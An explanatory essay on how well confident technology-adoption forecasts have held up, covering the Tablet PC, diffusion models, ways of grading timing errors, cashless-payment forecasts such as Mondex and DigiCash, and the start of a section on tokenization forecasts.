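# How accurate confident technology-adoption timelines have been, and what that implies for AI

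## How adoption forecasts are made and how their timing is graded

An adoption forecast predicts how widely people or firms will use a technology by a given date, not whether the technology will exist. Manufacturers issue such forecasts when they launch products, market-research firms sell them, and governments plan around them. Many of the forecast dates passed decades ago, so anyone can check those forecasts against what happened. Forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon transform the economy are partly adoption forecasts. Many of their dates are still in the future, so the record of older forecasts is one of the few ways to judge them. Using that record requires establishing what each forecaster claimed and deciding how to measure a missed date.

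One example is the Tablet PC, a notepad-sized Windows computer with a pen. On 11 November 2001, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, showed prototypes at a trade show in Las Vegas and predicted that within five years the Tablet PC would be "the most popular form of PC sold in America", according to Microsoft's *Gates Showcases Tablet PC, Xbox at COMDEX* (2001). The five years ended in late 2006. The research firm IDC put tablets at about 2 percent of the laptops shipped that year, a figure cited in Computerwoche's *Eight reasons tablet PCs have missed the mainstream*.

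Gates made four claims in that speech. The first was that the tablet worked; he was already using one as his everyday computer. The second was that it would go on sale in the second half of 2002, which it did, on 7 November, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Tablet PC Launches* (2002). The third was about what most buyers would choose, and the fourth was that technology would bring twice the productivity gains of the 1990s over the coming decade. A forecaster can be right about the first two kinds of claim and badly wrong about the others.

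A technology's capability date is the year it first does its task reliably under real conditions. A stage demonstration is not enough to establish that date. Five years after the speech, the Gartner analyst Leslie Fiering was still warning that handwriting recognition failed on "chicken scrawl". The adoption date is the year use reaches the share the forecaster named, and the adoption lag is the gap between the two dates. Part of the lag is often a wait for complements, which are other things that must exist or change before the technology is useful. Tablets lacked software written for a pen, and they also cost $200 to $300 more than an ordinary laptop.

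Which of these dates counts depends on how the forecast is worded. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives flying cars as an example. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

### The S-shaped curve

Gates offered a date without showing any working. Forecasters who do show it often start from an S-shaped curve of diffusion, the spread of a technology through its possible users over time. A few people take the technology up, others copy them, growth speeds up, and then it slows as the number of people still without it runs down. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes the logistic curve, the simplest version, as the path that new technologies tend to follow. Sandberg, Armstrong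 and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from its growth equation, which has the solution on the right:

$$y'(t) = k\,y(t)\left(1 - \frac{y(t)}{L}\right), \qquad y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here y is the share of people using the technology, k is the early growth rate, L is the ceiling that y approaches, and t₀ is the time when y reaches half of L. While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and y grows almost exponentially. As y nears L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to almost nothing.

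Suppose that 1 percent of households own some device today. The date at which half of all households own one depends heavily on k and L:

| Growth rate k | Ceiling L | Share after 3 years | Years until 50% of households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 4.3% | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 3.2% | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 4.2% | 11.4 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 3.2% | 14.2 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 4.2% | never |

Lowering the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.4 means that 1.5 percent of households own the device after the first year instead of 1.6 percent, but it delays the halfway mark by more than two years. The ceiling is even harder to estimate from early data because it barely affects the early figures. After three years, the three cases with a growth rate of 0.5 are within a fifth of a percentage point of each other, a difference that most household surveys would miss. Yet one of them reaches half of households in nine years,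 and another never does.

Frank Bass, in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), gave the curve a behavioural footing and tested it on sales of eleven products. The Bass model separates two reasons to buy. Outside influence, p, covers advertising and anything else that works on people regardless of what others have done. Imitation, q, grows in strength with the share who have already bought. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the equation and its solution, where F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, and s is short for p + q:

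$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F), \qquad F(t) = \frac{p\,(e^{st} - 1)}{p\,e^{st} + q}$$

*The Bass Model*, a teaching note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, forecasts sales of a room temperature control unit with 16 million eventual buyers, using 0.1 for outside influence (p) and 0.41 for imitation (q). Nobody owns the product at the start of year one, so only outside influence operates, and a tenth of the market, 1.6 million people, buys. In year two, imitation adds about 4 percentage points to the chance that each remaining person buys, and sales rise to about 2 million. Sales peak at about 2.5 million in year four and then fall because too few potential buyers are left.

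Adoption reaches its halfway point, where F is one half, at time ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q). The online textbook chapter *Product Adoption and Diffusion* puts average values of p between 0.0007 and 0.03, and of q between 0.38 and 0.53. With q fixed at 0.4, lowering p from the top of its range to the bottom moves the halfway point from a little over six years to almost sixteen. Varying q across its range, with p fixed at 0.01, moves it by only about two years. The date therefore depends most on how fast the first buyers arrive, and a forecaster writing before launch has no sales from which to estimate that.

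Forecasters usually get around this by borrowing p and q from similar products. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 fitted models for this purpose and related the parameters to the type of innovation, the country and the fitting method. Lilien and colleagues point out that most of the past data come from products that succeeded, so a forecaster who borrows from them is assuming the new product will succeed. Waiting for real sales figures avoids this problem, but by then the firm has already made its main investment decisions.

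Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that coincide exactly until use reaches half the ceiling, so even unlimited, perfectly accurate early sales data could not show a forecaster which ceiling applies, and real data are noisier. They cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that fitted an S-curve to COVID-19 cases and predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. The handbook *Forecasting* (2020) warns that curve-fitting software makes the curve level off as early and as low as its settings allow, and advises choosing the highest ceiling available. Setting the ceiling too low makes forecasts too cautious, while borrowing from past successes makes them too bold, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

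*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) reports that a Bass model fitted to early rooftop solar adoption missed the number of adopters in later quarters by 47 percent on average, against 16 percent for a model of how households decide whether to buy. The early data did not yet show an S-curve. The ceiling on adoption may also change. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) let each technology's ceiling rise as related technologies develop, which is one way to account for complements. They found only a limited number of formal diffusion models for AI.

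### Measuring a missed date

Signed timing error is the year an event happened minus the year the forecaster gave for it, so a positive number means the event came late. Absolute error is the size of that difference, ignoring the sign. Grading a large set of forecasts requires both, because early and late errors cancel out in a signed average. If one event comes six years late and another six years early, the average signed error is zero, but the average absolute error is six years. The delay ratio is the actual wait divided by the wait the forecaster expected. A ratio of 1 means the event came on time, and a ratio of 2 means the wait was twice as long as forecast.

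Gates made his forecast in 2001, and it was due in 2006. On a generous reading, the event came in 2012, when tablets outsold notebook computers in the United States, according to Quartz's *Tablets will outsell notebooks in 2013, for the first time ever*. The signed error is therefore +6 years, the absolute error is 6 years, and the delay ratio is 2.2 (11 years divided by 5 years).

Some studies grade forecasts as pass or fail. Mullins counts a forecast as successful if the event falls within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date, which is equivalent to a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens from 1997 to 2003. Gates's forecast had a five-year horizon, so it fails because the event did not happen within a year and a half of the predicted date, from about May 2005 to May 2008.

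The rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts, so a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a success. Mullins calls the 30 percent figure subjective and reran the test with tolerances from zero to 100 percent. Mullins also applies a stricter test to phrases like "within five years", treating them as a range from the year of the forecast to the final year. The forecast then succeeds only if the event falls inside the range, and Mullins measures the error from the midpoint. By this measure, Gates was off by eight and a half years.

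The measures can also rank forecasts differently. Microsoft predicted sales of 1 million tablets in 2003, but sales didn't reach that level until 2006, according to Computerwoche. Gartner's forecast of 230,000 for 2003 was only about 5,000 too high, so a good forecast for that year was possible. Microsoft's signed error is +3 years, half of Gates's. But if Microsoft made the prediction at the launch in late 2002, sales took four years to reach a level predicted for one year out, which gives a delay ratio of 4. The error in years matters to someone with a fixed deadline. The ratio is more useful for comparing a two-year forecast with a twenty-year one, though it is unstable when the horizon is very short.

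### Forecasts that are hard to grade

A forecast is unresolved if its date has passed and the event hasn't happened. At the end of 2009, for example, a grader could have said only that Gates's forecast was at least three years late. Unresolved forecasts have no final timing error, and analysts are tempted to leave them out. Mullins calculated timing errors for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical sample, the ones whose events had occurred. Some of the others predicted that a condition would persist, so lateness doesn't apply to them, but the averages also excluded any predicted event that had not yet happened or never would.

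Leaving out events that have not yet happened can make the average delay look much shorter. Suppose three events were forecast for 2010, and one happened on time, one happened in 2014 and one had still not happened in 2026. The average delay is two years for the first two events, but at least 6.7 years if the third is counted at its minimum delay of 16 years. The median for all three is four years however late the third turns out to be, so it is the safer summary when a minority of cases are unresolved.

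Definitions cause more argument. Gates was describing a full-powered PC that ran Windows XP, but the tablets that overtook notebooks a decade later were mostly iPads and their rivals, and analysts disagree on whether those are PCs. Canalys' *PC shipments up 18% in Q4 as tablets reach almost 50%* (2014) included tablets and reported that the market grew in the last quarter of 2013, with tablets making up 48.3 percent of shipments. Gartner (2014) excluded iPads and similar tablets, and reported that worldwide PC shipments fell by about 7 percent in the same quarter. Gates was late if these tablets count as PCs, and if they don't, his forecast was still unresolved seven years after its date.

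Smaller choices about how to define adoption also change the result. Eddy (2012), in *Tablet Sales to Rise Dramatically During Holiday Shopping Season*, reported a market forecast that North American tablets would pass notebooks in the final quarter of 2012, but not over a full year until 2013. Using the full-year measure would add a year to the error. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) measured this effect for digital audio and video. Raising the adoption threshold from 1 to 10 percent shifted the date by a year or two. Changing the required performance, from a song to an album or from a video clip to a high-definition film, shifted it by up to six years. The meaning of "self-driving" has also changed over time.

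Old wording can make a forecast impossible to grade. Mullins found a 1964 forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Taken literally, the error is minus 42 years, so the researchers assumed they were misreading it. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia, which no longer exists. Even when a forecast gives a precise number, it can be unclear what was being forecast. *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, in Invention & Technology, reports that AT&T officials expected the Picturephone, the company's video telephone, to have 1,000,000 subscribers by 1980. Video calls became common decades later on other companies' devices, so a grader has to decide whether the officials were forecasting the adoption of video calling or of the Picturephone itself.

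Claims with no date can't be graded. Directions on Microsoft noted at the launch that Microsoft saw the Tablet PC as an "eventual replacement" for notebooks. No sales figure from any year could contradict that, or Fiering's later verdict that the tablet was important technology "slow in coming". People who call a technology inevitable are often making this kind of claim. It may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to build a factory this year or in fifteen years. Mullins's dictionary of forecasting language makes some vague phrases testable by defining "soon" as one to five years and "not too distant future" as six to ten, but it excludes "in the future" as too vague.

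A dated forecast can also become impossible to grade if each revision replaces the last. When the Tablet PC went on sale, forecasters expected sales of 14 million by 2007. By August 2005, IDC was projecting 14 million by 2009, according to BetaNews' *Tablet PC Platform in Trouble?* (2005). IDC later forecast 7 million for 2010, then cut that to 5 million. A grader who keeps only the latest version will never find a forecast that has come due, so graders need to keep the original date alongside every revision.

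## Electronic money and the cashless society

Forecasters have expected electronic payments to replace cash since the 1950s. American bankers and consultants made the early forecasts before anyone had built the necessary equipment, and those forecasts failed partly because the technology was late. Later forecasts failed mainly because people didn't want electronic cash. In the 1990s, banks in Britain and Canada issued a version that worked, but most people who could have used it kept using coins and cards.

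### The "checkless" society

In 1954, American researchers and consultants began discussing a "checkless society", in which banks would send each other electronic messages instead of paper cheques. *How the Future Shaped the Past* (Bátiz-Lazo, Haigh and Stearns, 2011) traces how this became the standard view among American bankers. Cheques were a growing burden. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, processed 14 billion in 1955 and nearly 22 billion a decade later. Someone had to sort each one and carry it back to the branch that issued it, at an estimated cost of $3.5 billion a year. Some consultants expected notes and coins to disappear too.

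John Diebold, the consultant who had popularised the word "automation", wrote in 1967 that the cashless society was "no longer an option but a necessity". George Mitchell, a Federal Reserve governor, predicted in 1966 that cheques would disappear "probably much sooner than most of us expect". Neither gave a date, but in 1967 Dale Reistad, director of automation at the American Bankers Association, called it "nearly inevitable" that the banks would develop a checkless system by 1980. He expected a drastic fall in cash use soon afterwards.

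In Britain, a 1970 book based on the BBC series *Tomorrow's World* predicted that the Bank of England would withdraw cash in 2008. The same timeline put a Soviet landing on Mars in 1988 and fusion power in 1996. Its computing predictions were much more accurate, with terminals entering homes by 1980 and a "world computer-information bank" opening in 1994. Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues say that the book was largely right about the technology but underestimated how long old and new technologies could coexist.

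Banks spent money based on these forecasts. Reistad's association set up a Checkless Society Committee, asked manufacturers to develop shop terminals and held workshops for bankers across the country. The Bank of Delaware ran a trial in 1967 in which shops received instant payment through customers' machine-readable cards. In surveys from the period, at least 70 percent of bankers said credit cards were the first step towards the cashless society and that they were entering the credit card business to be ready for it. But no such payment system was in commercial operation, and the technology for one did not yet exist.

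In 1975, the credit-card organisation that soon renamed itself Visa launched Entrée, a debit card that worked wherever shops took its credit cards. Fewer than 1 percent of its member banks issued it. PIN terminals were still very expensive, so Entrée relied on signatures and paper sales slips, and customers could still overdraw their accounts, which many bankers had expected the cashless society to prevent. Visa also required every participating bank to accept every other bank's cards, while large banks such as Citibank wanted private networks to give them an advantage over rivals.

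The bankers had agreed that cheques and cash would disappear, but not on what would replace them. Batíz Lazo, Haigh and Stearns (2012), in *Will We Ever Have a Case Free Society?*, count six groups with competing plans in the early 1970s. They included the Federal Reserve, which wanted to run a central system, and big retailers, which had issued more credit cards than all the banks combined. A forecast that something will disappear can attract wide support because people can accept it without agreeing on a replacement.

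Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues argue that belief in an inevitable cashless society itself drove investment. Banks that rejected the forecast seemed outdated, and supporters could explain each failed project as a temporary setback. If so, the 70 percent figure was weaker evidence than it looked, because many of the bankers had heard the same speakers and read the same trade press. The spending also helped make the forecast more accurate, since card networks and terminals from those decades still carry many payments. It's hard to say how much of this investment the forecasts caused, because the cost of cheques also gave banks a reason to computerise. However, American banks in the 1960s were reliably profitable and under little pressure to cut costs.

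### How Mondex and DigiCash worked

An ordinary debit card tells a bank to move money between accounts. A Mondex card held the money itself, as a balance on a tamper-resistant chip. Tim Jones and Graham Higgins, two managers at Britain's National Westminster Bank, came up with it in 1990. Stalder, in *Failures and successes*, describes how value moved through the system:

1. A company called the Originator created Mondex value on a special card and sold it to banks. It held an equal amount of ordinary money in reserve.
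2. A customer moved money from a bank account onto a Mondex card, usually at a cash machine.
3. At the till, the customer's card and the shop's card went into a reader, and each chip checked that the other was genuine.
4. The chips exchanged a digitally signed request and receipt. If the customer had £20 and spent £3, the customer's balance fell to £17 and the shop's rose by £3.
5. The payment was final, and no bank had to approve it. The shop could deposit the money later.

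Mondex also let two people pay each other directly, while every other smartcard system needed a third party to clear the payment. Its weakness was that anyone who broke into a chip might be able to create money. Security researchers at Cambridge warned in 1996 that "smartcards are broken routinely", and a Dutch consultant demonstrated an attack on a similar chip the following year. Mondex won the highest available European security rating in 1999, but no trial was big enough to show whether the system could withstand criminals if it carried a whole national currency.

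DigiCash, a company founded by the cryptographer David Chaum, designed electronic cash for the internet. Its coins were numbers stored on a customer's computer and could be copied perfectly, so the bank had to check that nobody spent a coin twice. Chaum also wanted to stop the bank from tracking who spent what, and his solution was a blind signature, which works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The bank signs the outside, and the signature goes through to a slip inside that the bank never sees.

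The bank publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power d and keeping the remainder after division by n. Raising the result to the power e undoes this, so anyone can check a signature but only the bank can make one. The customer's computer picks a random serial number and scrambles it into a number m. It then picks another random number, r, and sends the bank m multiplied by r to the power e. The bank deducts the coin's value from the customer's account and signs what it received:

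$$(m\,r^{e})^{d} \equiv m^{d}\,r \pmod n$$

The customer's computer divides by r, which leaves m to the power d, a valid signature on a number that the bank has never seen. For example, take n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, with m = 5 and r = 2. The customer multiplies 5 by 2 cubed to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the bank the remainder, 7. The bank raises 7 to the power 7, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 28. The customer divides 28 by 2 to get 14. Since 14 cubed leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, the signature is valid, though the bank has seen only 7 and 28. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also use a different key for each denomination, so that a customer can't pass off a $1 coin as $100.

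When a customer spent a DigiCash coin, the shop sent it to the bank. The bank checked the coin's signature, made sure its serial number wasn't on the list of spent coins, and credited the shop. The bank knew the coin was valid but couldn't tell which customer had withdrawn it. DigiCash went live about a year before Mondex and filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

### The Swindon trial

In December 1994, Dave Birch, a consultant on the Mondex project, told *Wired* magazine that digital cash would "become ubiquitous" because it was "the cheapest way of moving money around". The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, an archive of early forecasts about the internet, records the quotation and an estimate that Mondex would have 40,000 cardholders in Swindon, in southern England. The technology writer Nicholas Negroponte called 1996 the "year of electronic cash". Donald Gleason, a smartcard executive, was more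 careful in the same issue of *Wired* as Birch. According to the database's *Paper money will probably never go away*, he expected electronic money to replace more and more notes and coins, but not all of them.

The Swindon trial began on 3 July 1995, when a 72-year-old newspaper seller took the first payment. Birch looked back on the trial twenty years later on the website of the consultancy Consult Hyperion. More than 700 of the town's 1,000 retailers signed up, and many liked the system because it had no transaction charge and left them with less cash to handle. But the banks issued only about 14,000 cards, roughly a third of the number expected. One news-stand manager said fewer than 1 percent of customers used the system.

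The trial closed in July 1998. Mondex had by then opened another in Guelph, Ontario, where almost all the downtown merchants took part and buses had card readers. Stalder reports that people there showed just as little interest and participants began to drop out. The Guelph trial ended in December 1998. A third trial, in Sherbrooke, Quebec, used more powerful cards that could also run other applications, but no merchants agreed to develop any. The banks ended the trial in early 2001.

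Based on the Mondex trial in Swindon, the capability date for electronic cash is about 1995, leaving aside doubts about security. The cards worked for everyday payments, although Birch's father often complained about the car-park machines. Mondex has no adoption date because it never came into wide use.

### Why shoppers kept using cash

A new way to pay has to attract shoppers and shops at the same time. Shoppers don't want a card that few shops accept, and shops don't want a terminal that few shoppers use. Each side can end up waiting for the other, even if both would gain from switching together. This is the two-sided adoption problem, and a simple condition describes the shopper's half of it:

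$$a \times N \times b > c$$

Here N is the number of purchases a shopper makes in a month, a is the share of them made at shops that take the card, b is the benefit of each card payment over the shopper's usual method, and c is the monthly trouble of getting and loading the card. Shops face a similar condition that depends on how many of their customers carry the card.

The main problem with Mondex in Swindon was that it offered shoppers too little benefit. Most shops had already joined, and signing up the rest would have added little. If a shopper made 40 small purchases a month and saved a penny's worth of effort on each, the card would be worth 28 pence a month with 70 percent of shops taking part, and 40 pence with all of them. Neither amount would justify the trouble of getting and using the card. Customers had to open an account, fill in forms and wait for the card to arrive by post.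 To load it at a cash machine, they first had to insert their ordinary bank card, at which point, as Birch says, they might as well take out cash.

Cash was free and worked everywhere, while Mondex worked only in places with a terminal, often shops that already took debit and credit cards. If customers lost a Mondex card, they lost the money on it. Stalder adds that the Canadian banks wouldn't say whether they would charge for the service later, and that they guaranteed the value on the cards only under pressure and only for the Guelph trial. Critics pointed out that the cards might record what people bought, even though Mondex had initially advertised them as anonymous.

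Mondex did better at the University of Exeter, where it ran for four or five years. A reader who commented on Birch's article recalled that every student and member of staff had a card, which worked in bars, shops, vending machines and photocopiers and also served as their library and identity card. Local pubs asked for terminals because the students already had cards, but the bank refused.

Birch's 1994 forecast rested on a calculation of transaction costs, which Birch revisited in a later article. Paying a gas bill cost 3 percent of the bill by credit card and 4 pence by direct debit, while sending Mondex money over the internet cost nothing. However, the calculation treated the cost of issuing cards and card readers as close to zero, and getting people to plug a reader into a computer was a huge barrier. Savings for banks and shops also gave shoppers no reason to switch unless someone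 passed those savings on. The research firm Datamonitor was also too optimistic, forecasting in 1996 that digital cash would make up about a quarter of online payments by 2002.

### How late the forecasts were

Americans used cash for 14 percent of their payments in 2025, down from about a third in 2016, according to a Federal Reserve survey (O'Brien and Phelps, 2026, *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*). Cash still accounted for about 20 percent of in-person payments. Its share by value is probably smaller, since five out of six in-person cash payments were under $25.

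Cash use varies much more across Europe. Cards overtook cash in euro-area shops for the first time in 2026, according to the European Central Bank's survey, *Card payments edge past cash in shops; euro area consumers want both* (2026). EconoTimes' *Cards overtake cash in euro area shops for first time, ECB says* (2026) puts cards at 45 percent of transactions, cash at 44 percent and mobile payments at 9 percent. In 2024, cash still made up 52 percent of transactions and 39 percent of their value, according to riskcompliance.biz's *Digital payments continue to rise, albeit at a slower pace* (2025). In Sweden, only 5 percent of people used cash for their latest shop purchase in 2025, down from 40 percent fifteen years earlier, according to the central bank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026). The figure was 2 percent in Norway and 8 percent in Denmark.

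The amount of cash in circulation has often grown even as people have used it less for payments. US currency in circulation rose from roughly $400 billion in 1995 to about $2.3 trillion at the end of 2024. Euro banknotes in circulation came to almost €1.6 trillion. Sweden is an exception, where the value of notes and coins fell by almost half between 2007 and the early 2020s. These totals include cash that people save rather than spend, and foreigners hold many of the dollars. O'Brien and Phelps found that 45 percent of Americans kept cash at home or elsewhere outside their wallets, and that the average amount stored had risen to $364. The payment surveys are therefore a better test of forecasts about how people will pay.

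None of the three dated forecasts below had come true by late 2026, so each error is a minimum.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Signed error | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks become "checkless" (Reistad) | 1967 | 1980 | at least +46 years | at least 4.5 |
| Bank of England withdraws cash (*Tomorrow's World*) | 1970 | 2008 | at least +18 years | at least 1.5 |
| Digital cash reaches a quarter of online payments (Datamonitor) | 1996 | 2002 | at least +24 years | at least 5 |

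Reistad's forecast was about how banks would clear payments, so a generous grader might accept electronic clearing of cheques that customers still wrote on paper. Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues note that American banks had to transport the paper itself until Congress changed the law in 2003. The error would therefore be smaller, but still at least +23 years, with a delay ratio of at least 2.8. The *Tomorrow's World* forecast fails Mullins's 30 percent test by only a few years because its long horizon extended the tolerance to 2019. Datamonitor's result could change if graders counted stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to ordinary currencies) and these came to account for a quarter of online payments.

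In 2015, Birch made the more testable forecast that cash would fall within a decade to perhaps a third of transactions by number and a tenth by value. Birch was writing mainly about Britain, where cash had fallen below a third of payments by 2020, at least five years earlier than forecast. The forecast was too bold for the euro area, where cash still made up 44 percent of transactions by number in 2026.

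### Where electronic payments spread quickly

Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile phone operator, launched M-Pesa in March 2007, and within about four years most Kenyan households were using it. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a small shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone account. The customer sends money by text message, and the recipient collects cash from another agent. Safaricom keeps funds in bank accounts to match customers' balances.

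M-Pesa's early users mostly wanted to send money to relatives far away. Many had no bank account, and the usual alternatives were to carry the cash themselves or send it with a friend or bus driver. M-Pesa was far safer and quicker, so each payment brought a large benefit. It also avoided much of the two-sided problem, because recipients could turn the money back into cash instead of finding a shop that accepted it. The phones and many of the agents were already in place.

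In 2016 an organisation set up by India's central bank and commercial banks launched the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts in seconds. A shopper scans a printed code with a phone and enters a PIN, and the two sides can use different banks and apps. The shop needs only the printed code and pays no fee on an ordinary payment from a bank account. The government also pushed people hard towards electronic payment in November 2016 by cancelling notes that made up 86 percent of the currency by value. UPI handled more than 10 billion payments in August 2023 and about 20 billion in August 2025. Even so, the value of cash in circulation roughly doubled between late 2016 and 2024.

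Brazil's central bank used regulation to tackle the two-sided problem. When it launched its instant payment system, Pix, in November 2020, it required every bank with more than 500,000 customer accounts to take part and made most payments free for individuals. Almost everyone with a bank account could therefore use it from the start. About two-thirds of Brazilian adults had sent or received a Pix payment within a year and a half.

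Hong Kong's Octopus card shows that a stored-value card like Mondex could succeed. Transport operators launched it in 1997, while the Swindon trial was still running, and passengers had a reason to use it every day. Shops and vending machines later began accepting it. By 2011 the card handled over 11 million transactions a day, about 40 percent of them outside transport, according to Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues. Tim Jones, one of Mondex's inventors, later told Birch that it would have been better to cover every bus or every car park than a whole town thinly.

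These systems gave people a bigger benefit than Mondex did, required less of them, or started with nearly everyone connected. UPI and Pix both run through banks, although Birch concluded from Mondex that banks were probably the wrong organisations to launch electronic cash. The main difference is that common rules required UPI and Pix banks to accept one another's payments, which the large American banks had resisted in the 1970s. Looking only at successes can also make the approach seem more reliable than it is. M-Pesa launched in South Africa in 2010 with much the same technology and closed there in 2016. South Africans were more likely to have bank accounts already, so they had less to gain from it.

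### Were the forecasters right about the direction?

The old forecasts were arguably early but correct. Cash use has fallen in nearly every rich country, and Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues agree that today's payment habits resemble what bankers imagined in the 1960s. In a 2025 Riksbank survey, 91 percent of respondents in Sweden had used the phone payment service Swish in the past month. Gleason predicted only that electronic money would replace more and more cash, and that forecast has held up well.

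But being right about the direction did not save the investors in Mondex. They correctly expected that people would use less cash and that a secure chip would help them pay, but the chips that succeeded were in debit cards and phones connected to ordinary bank accounts. A former Mondex employee, commenting on Birch's article, remembered the relief when the banks sold the business to Mastercard and no longer had to pay its running costs. Reistad's date also mattered to any bank deciding in 1967 whether to buy more cheque-sorting machines, because banks would need them for decades.

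It is also not clear that cash will disappear. The *2026 Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (Federal Reserve Financial Services, 2026) reports that US payment habits have barely changed for three years, and O'Brien and Phelps found that more than 90 percent of consumers had no plans to stop using cash. This could be a temporary pause in the S-shaped curve of adoption or a ceiling well below 100 percent. Lepecq (2026), chair of the cash-focused group CashEssentials, reports that among euro-area companies with physical premises, the share accepting cash rose from 90 percent in 2024 to 92 percent in 2026.

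Sweden has come closest to a cashless society, and its authorities are now trying to keep cash available. In March 2026 the Riksbank (2026) advised households to keep 1,000 kronor in cash at home per adult, enough for about a week of essential purchases, in case a crisis or war disrupted electronic payments. The government has also proposed legislation to strengthen the position of cash.

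## Tokenization of financial assets

Tokenization means recording ownership of an asset, such as a bond or a fund share, as a digital token on a blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many computers share and update under common rules, so no single firm has to keep the master copy. Since 2015, consultants and banks have forecast that trillions of dollars in assets would move onto blockchains by a specific year. Most of those years are still ahead, but some forecasters also published figures for intermediate years, and several have already revised their forecasts.

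### How a tokenized bond works

When an investor buys an ordinary bond, several firms record the trade separately. Brokers log it, a clearing house works out what each broker owes, a central depository updates the record of who owns the bond, and banks move the money. The firms then check their records against each other. The process usually takes a day or two.

Kumar, Suresh and colleagues, in *Relevance of on-chain asset tokenization in ‘crypto winter’*, describe how a bond works as a set of tokens:

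1. The issuer and a tokenization platform agree the terms, including the token's legal form and who may hold it.
2. Investors subscribe and pay.
3. The platform creates the tokens and sends them to the investors' digital wallets, and the issuer gets the money.
4. Investors trade the tokens, if the terms allow it. A program on the blockchain, known as a smart contract, blocks transfers to anyone who isn't eligible.
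5. The platform pays interest to whoever holds the tokens.
6. At maturity, investors get their money back and the platform destroys the tokens.

If the money is also on a blockchain, the token and the payment can change hands in a single step, so that either both move or neither does. This atomic settlement removes the risk that one side delivers and the other fails to pay. But brokers may need much more cash on hand during the day if every trade settles immediately. Normally, a broker that buys $100 million of bonds in a day and sells $95 million pays only the $5 million difference.

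The promised savings come mostly from eliminating duplicate records and the staff who reconcile them. *Approaching the Tokenization Tipping Point* (2025), by the blockchain payments company Ripple and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), estimates that an issuer selling $1 billion of bonds a year could save $2 million to $3 million. Elsewhere, the report puts the saving on $100 billion of bonds at $40 million to $60 million, a fifth of that rate. Its largest estimate is for trade finance, where a firm handling $50 billion of trade would save $2 billion to $4 billion a year. However, three of the four major blockchain ventures in trade finance had already shut down, according to Ledger Insights' *BCG, Ripple predict tokenization to reach $18.9 trillion by 2033*.

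### The forecasts

The earliest target came from the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), which asked technology executives and experts when 10 percent of global GDP would be on blockchains and received 816 responses. The average answer was 2027, and 58 percent of respondents expected it by 2025. The average left out everyone who answered "never", which made the date earlier. The question was also oddly worded, because GDP measures annual output, while a blockchain records wealth people already hold. The Forum's starting figure was the value of all bitcoin, about $20 billion, or 0.025 percent of global GDP.

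In a 2022 report for BCG and the Singapore tokenization exchange ADDX, Kumar and colleagues forecast $16.1 trillion of tokenized assets by 2030. They called this "highly conservative" and gave a best case of $68 trillion. Their $16.1 trillion total is again 10 percent of global GDP, and they credit the Forum's council as a source. In their chart, the share of GDP rises by exactly 1.5 percentage points every year from 2025 to 2030, so they probably drew a straight line to the 10 percent target. If so, they applied a target that included bitcoin to a total that excluded bitcoin.

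McKinsey's *The tides of tokenization* summarises a much lower June 2024 forecast of nearly $2 trillion by 2030. McKinsey based its growth rate on earlier financial products, according to Ledger Insights' *McKinsey estimates tokenization will be less than $2 trillion by 2030*. Credit cards and exchange-traded funds grew by about 100 percent a year in their first five years and by about 50 percent a year after that, so McKinsey assumed 75 percent.

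The two newest forecasts date from 2026. In *Tokenization 2030*, a report from the bank Citi, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) expect $5.5 trillion by 2030. BCG's *Getting Real About Digital Assets* (2026) forecasts up to $88 trillion, but for 2035.

| Made | Forecaster | Target | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | World Economic Forum survey | 10% of global GDP by 2027 | Everything on blockchains, including bitcoin |
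| 2022 | BCG and ADDX (Kumar and colleagues) | $16.1 trillion by 2030 | Tokenized assets, without cryptocurrencies |
| 2024 | McKinsey | Nearly $2 trillion by 2030 (range $1–4 trillion) | Tokenized assets, without about $1.1 trillion of cash and deposits |
| 2025 | Ripple and BCG | $9.4 trillion by 2030 | Tokenized assets, stablecoins and bank deposits |
| June 2026 | Citi (Sharma and colleagues) | $5.5 trillion by 2030 (range $2.7–8.2 trillion) | Tokenized securities and funds, without stablecoins |
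| August 2026 | BCG | Up to $88 trillion by 2035 | Tokenized assets, without stablecoins and deposits |

### How the totals compare so far

The size of the market depends heavily on what counts as a tokenized asset. *A New Framework for Tokenized Assets* (Choe, 2026) explains how the data company RWA.xyz divides them into two types. Owners can move "distributed" assets to wallets outside the issuing platform and trade them with other people. They can't do this with "represented" assets, which use the blockchain mainly for bookkeeping.

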